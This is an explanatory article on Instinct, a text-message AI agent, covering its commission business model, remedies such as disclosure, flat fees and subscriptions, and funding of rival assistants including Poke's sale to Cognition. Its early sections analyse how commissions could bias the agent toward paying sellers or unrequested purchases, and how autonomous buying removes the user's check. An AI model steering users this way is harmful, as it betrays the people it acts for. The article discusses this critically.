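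The conflict extends beyond the choice of seller, because some of the errands that made Instinct popular earn no commission. A gym won't pay to lose a member, and Comcast won't pay to have a customer's bill reduced, yet the agent uses just as much computing on these jobs as on a sale. Z Finance describes users who ask Instinct to help them save a certain amount in a month, and a company that relies on commissions earns less when they succeed.

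Other users do the opposite. In another of Shinn's examples in Z Finance, people scan their wardrobe, face and figure, and Instinct searches dozens of online stores and shows them wearing complete outfits. Some receive three new looks a day and can buy one with a tap. These users asked for the suggestions, but the same feature could easily become a daily sales pitch. An agent that starts work on its own can also suggest things nobody requested, and commissions give the company an incentive to have it do so when the user is most likely to give in.

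When an assistant only suggests a product, the user still decides whether to buy it. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which shoppers rejected about six in ten products that AI assistants proposed. An agent that buys without asking removes this check, so requiring approval for purchases would protect users from biased choices as well as mistakes.

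Amazon faces a similar question with its own agent. In November it began letting invited American customers reorder products, track prices and buy by texting a contact called Alexa Shopping. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that Amazon didn't say whether the replies would include advertising. But customers know that Amazon is a shop and can discount its advice accordingly, whereas Instinct's main appeal is that it works for them.

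### Disclosure, flat fees and subscriptions

In American law, a human agent generally can't take a payment from the other side of a deal without the consent of the person they represent. Instinct's terms, as Zeeb describes them, appoint it as the user's agent for binding transactions, so the same rule might apply to Spear Street. The company could probably get consent through its terms of service, but few people would read that clause.

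Stating the payment in the recommendation itself would be more honest. Instinct could text, for example, that the first hotel pays it $30 and the second $82.50. In 2019, after an investigation by Britain's competition authority, several large hotel booking sites agreed to a milder form of disclosure, telling customers when commissions affected the order of their search results.

Disclosure is a weak remedy by itself. In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose the promoted books. A dollar amount might work better because it shows the size of the conflict of interest, but it only helps if the user also sees the alternative. Showing the alternative takes up space in a text message, and Shinn estimates that people read only about half of the second line.

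A flat fee would do more to stop hotels from buying an advantage. If every hotel paid $20 per stay, Instinct would earn the same from a cheap room as from an expensive one, and no hotel could gain by offering more. Instinct would still favour hotels that pay over hotels that don't, unless it kept payments out of the choice altogether. A flat fee would also mean giving up the 30% commissions that make the plan attractive to investors. Instinct could instead pass anything above a standard commission on to the user as a discount.

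Sacra's *Trust First Agent Monetization* favours subscriptions as the main income, with referral fees used only where the user has already said what they want and the choice of seller matters little. Sacra argues that once an agent can complete the purchase, even a small bias in ranking changes what people buy. It adds that companies such as Super.com, which combines memberships with travel commissions, can take sellers' money more safely because customers already see them as intermediaries.

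Spear Street would struggle to support itself on subscriptions at first. If all 100,000 users paid $20 a month, the price of Muse's cheaper paid plan, it would earn $24 million a year. To match the $60 million case, every user would have to pay $50 a month. Some of Instinct's early users would surely pay that, since $50 is little to somebody who delegates $10,000 of spending a year, but many others would leave for a free rival.

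The comparison changes if Instinct reaches ordinary households. A user who spends $1,000 a year through the agent would bring in $60 in commissions at the same average 6% rate, or $5 a month. A $20 monthly subscription would earn as much if only one user in four bought it. With subscriptions instead of commissions, the company would also have no reason to care which hotel users chose.

Britain tried something similar with financial advice at the end of 2012, when its regulator banned most commissions on new retail investment advice and advisers had to charge their clients openly. The ban removed an obvious reason to recommend the product that paid best, but many advisers stopped serving people with little money to invest. Shinn wants Instinct to be free for a billion people, and a subscription would probably exclude many of them. Spear Street could offer both a free version that earns flat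 commissions and a paid version that takes nothing from sellers.

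## Investment in other text-message assistants after the round

Investors don't appear to have rushed into text-message assistants after Instinct's $1 billion round. Four startups with related products announced a total of $206 million in funding in October 2026, about a fifth of what Instinct raised. More than half of that went to a company that was already negotiating in August, and it isn't clear that any of the four companies' products works mainly by text.

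The evidence is limited, though. Dotson names Wajo, Ollie and Poke as Instinct's closest startup rivals, among roughly a dozen competing products. Ollie raised its money before Instinct's round, Poke's owners had already sold the company, and Wajo doesn't seem to have announced a round. The table below is incomplete. It leaves out Lindy and Tomo, for example, and startups often don't announce small rounds for months.

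### Rounds before and after 28 September

Dashes mark gaps in the record.

| Company | Date in 2026 | New money | Valuation | Investors | What the product does differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poke | April | $10 million | $300 million | Spark Capital and General Catalyst, among others | Offers ready-made automations that users can share |
| Town | June | $55 million | – | – | Gives each employee of a business an assistant |
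| Ollie | 8 September | $7.5 million | – | – | Coordinates a family's schedules, meals and payments by text |
| Ambi | 13 October | $26 million | – | Luminous Ventures and Huaqin Technology co-led | – |
| Town | 19 October | $108 million | $1 billion | Forerunner Ventures and Menlo Ventures co-led | Assistants can now also work with customers |
| Nous | 26 October | $17 million | – | Heartcore Capital and Mosaic Ventures | Works for a household |
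| Wabi | 29 October | $55 million | $1.25 billion | – | "Built for life together" |

Town allows the cleanest comparison of prices before and after Instinct's round. On 27 August Renbarger and Newcomer reported that it was in talks at a $1 billion valuation, with Index Ventures leading. Dina (2026), in *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up*, gives the same valuation in October, although Forerunner and Menlo led the round in the end. Instinct's valuation had quadrupled in the meantime, and Town's hadn't moved. (Town and its investors may have settled the price before 28 September, in which case Instinct's round came too late to affect it.)

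Town also has paying customers. Z Potentials' *速递｜AI助手创企Town获超1亿美元投资，估值已达独角兽级别* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, Town's annual recurring revenue reached millions of dollars within weeks of its public launch in June. If that meant $5 million, investors paid a high price of 200 times revenue, about four times Cognition's multiple in May. Each employee's assistant, called a Townie, connects to email, calendars and other work systems, and can share approved information with colleagues' Townies.

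Wabi published the press release *Wabi Raises $55 Million At A $1.25 Billion Valuation* (2026) shortly after its public launch. Poke was at a similar stage in April, when investors valued it at $300 million, less than a quarter of Wabi's valuation. This suggests that valuations of assistant companies rose over the summer. Instinct's September round wasn't necessarily the cause, because investors had already valued Instinct at $2.5 billion by August.

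Investors weren't paying such prices for everything that looked like a personal agent. Almost 250,000 British homes use Nous, an agent from a London company, according to *Nous raises $17M to expand its household AI agent beyond the UK* (Dina, 2026). That is more than twice Instinct's number of users, but Nous raised about a sixtieth as much money. If the investors bought a typical 20% of the company, they valued it at $85 million, or $340 per home. A home that uses Nous for an occasional chore is worth less than a person who hands over their inbox, but the gap in valuation per user is still very large.

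The Ambi and Ollie rounds are harder to interpret. *Yapay zeka destekli kişisel asistanlar geliştiren Ambi, 26 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (Webrazzi, 2026) describes Ambi as a developer of AI personal assistants. One of its lead investors, Huaqin, is a large Chinese company that makes phones and other electronics for well-known brands, so it may want an assistant to put in its devices. Judging by the description in *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026), Ollie is the closest of these products to Instinct. The San Diego company's round came three weeks before Instinct's and was the smallest on the list.

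Funding rounds usually take weeks to negotiate, so some of the October deals were probably well advanced before Instinct's announcement. Investment prompted by the announcement would appear mostly in November and later, but the known rounds all date from October. Levenza, which appeared in November, offers consumer-style agents to business workers and has no outside investors, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Bootstrapped startup Levenza brings consumer-style personal agents to business workers*.

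Investors can also fund the companies that supply assistants instead of choosing an assistant. Linq, which runs messaging and other infrastructure for AI agents, raised $90 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to TrustList's *Linq raises $90 million led by Andreessen Horowitz for AI agent infrastructure*. Linq can do well whichever assistant succeeds, provided that assistant buys its messaging from an outside supplier.

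### The sale of Poke

Poke is the only one of these assistants known to have been sold. Cognition bought it in July, four months after its public launch. Claw Times, citing a TechCrunch report of 8 April, says the ten-person company had raised $10 million on top of a $15 million seed round, at a post-money valuation of $300 million.

The co-founder Marvin von Hagen confirmed a price in the "low nine figures", according to Malhotra, who writes the newsletter *Partner Growth*. That suggests a price between $100 million and roughly $300 million, so Cognition probably paid less than investors had valued Poke at in April.

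Suppose the price was $150 million. The investors who put in $10 million in April owned about 3.3% of the company, which would have been worth $5 million. With the usual preferred shares, they would have taken back their $10 million instead and broken even. The founders and early employees could still have done very well.

Malhotra reports that hundreds of thousands of people used Poke and that it handled 100 million messages in three months. In June it became the first AI agent that Apple approved for Messages for Business, which gave it an official route to iPhone users. Yet it struggled to earn revenue and, according to Malhotra, lost money on every message. Its users weren't especially demanding. Even if there were only 200,000 of them, they averaged fewer than six messages a day, compared with the 135 a day that Sheel Mohnot exchanged with Instinct.

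Malhotra concludes that standalone consumer assistants are the first losers from the deal, because "engagement without economics is a feature, not a company". The sale supports a narrower claim, that a small company with $25 million had trouble paying for the inference a popular assistant needs. Spear Street has raised 54 times as much, so it can lose money for much longer, but more funding doesn't lower the cost of serving each user.

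The price is also a poor guide to what a consumer assistant is worth, because Cognition wanted Poke partly for its use with Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Von Hagen has described Poke coordinating several Devin sessions and carrying memory between them. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, and another co-founder, Walden Yan, had also personally invested in Poke before the acquisition. Because Cognition already knew the business well, it may have paid more or less than an open auction would have brought. Still, at $300 million and 200,000 users, Cognition would have paid $1,500 per user, and probably paid less, while Instinct's investors paid about $100,000 per user.

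The companies said that von Hagen's team would keep running Poke and that nothing would change for users before the end of 2026. Next year Poke is due to start using Cognition's own model, SWE-1.7, for some tasks. Malhotra notes that Cognition gave a similar assurance when it bought the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, then laid off 30 people within three weeks and offered buyouts to about 200 others. Windsurf's founders had already left by then, so Poke's team may fare better. Poke is still available to consumers, with a free plan and paid plans at $19 and $199 a month, according to a guide by its competitor Pally.

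### Chinese personal agents

Z Finance reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Manus had all launched personal agents by the end of September, but doesn't name the products or give dates. Manus, which started in China and later moved to Singapore, had released its agent in March 2025. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, previewed a version of its Doubao assistant that could operate other apps through the screen of a ZTE phone. Some users then had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating that app.

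Tencent owns WeChat, so its position in China is much like Meta's with WhatsApp. It is less clear which product Z Finance means. These examples provide little evidence about startup funding, since ByteDance and Tencent can pay for an agent out of their existing profits.

### Is there too much money in the category?

The case for investing is that a personal agent could become the place where people start most things they do online. If somebody texts an agent instead of opening a travel site, the site's design and recommended hotels lose much of their value, and the agent's maker gains influence over where the money goes. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, who hosts the podcast and invests in startups, told Shinn that personal agents are roughly where AI coding was a year earlier and could affect the world far more. The comparison has some basis, since coding agents quickly became a very large business.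 But programmers' employers had an obvious reason to pay for them, and it is less obvious who will pay for a consumer's errands.

The rounds show that some investors believe this argument, but don't prove it right, and the investors' own experience may mislead them. Renbarger and Newcomer observed in August that venture capitalists seemed to be the products' power users. They travel constantly, have crowded calendars and are used to having assistants. They can therefore judge well whether an agent works, but their experience is a poor guide to how many other people need one.

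One objection is that the products are too similar, since Heath thought Instinct and Poke both seemed to run on other companies' models. Sacra's *Instinct Faces Multi-Front Competition* argues that companies that own the operating system or the main chat app can copy a broad assistant fastest. A startup then risks becoming a "thin wrapper" around other people's technology. Specialists such as Lindy, which handles inboxes, scheduling and meeting notes, could also take the best-defined work.

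OpenAI has already copied Instinct's text-message interface. On 28 October, a month after Instinct's announcement, it let ChatGPT Pro subscribers text their Dot agents through iMessage and RCS, the successor to SMS on Android phones. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*, mentions photos, voice messages and proactive updates, which were much of what made Instinct feel new in August.

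Two assistants that use the same model can differ in quality. Cognition had money, engineers and its own model, but it bought Poke's team instead of copying the product. Funding rounds don't show which assistant is better. A fair test would give several assistants the same errands without telling users which one they had.

Another objection is that users can leave easily. Pally says that it has no waiting list and that its free plan is almost unlimited, so trying a rival takes little more than a text message. Shinn answers that an agent becomes more useful as it learns about its user. That is true, but much of what it learns comes from the user's mailbox, which stays with Google, and a new assistant can read the same ten years of mail after one tap. The user would lose the old agent's notes, the passwords in its vault and its links to friends' agents, which may matter more as people delegate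 more. To measure how easily people switch, the companies would have to publish how many users have two assistants and which one they keep.

The last objection is that investors are simply following one deal. Unlike the others, this objection can be partly tested against the rounds, and so far they give little sign that investors were following Instinct's September round. Town's price was under discussion a month earlier, and Nous raised a modest sum. But investors may well have been following Instinct since the summer. Town's talks became public the day after the Wall Street Journal reported Instinct's $2.5 billion valuation, and by then Renbarger and Newcomer were already writing of a "frenzy". A clearer test will come when these startups need money again, because investors will by then have many months of data on which users stayed and which paid.

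Several of the startups can fail even if investors haven't put too much money into the category. Town, Wabi and Instinct were together worth $12.25 billion at their latest valuations. If one of them eventually reached $50 billion, the investors as a group would do well even if the other two closed. But Instinct accounts for 82% of the $12.25 billion, so whether investors have overpaid for personal agents depends mostly on how Instinct does.
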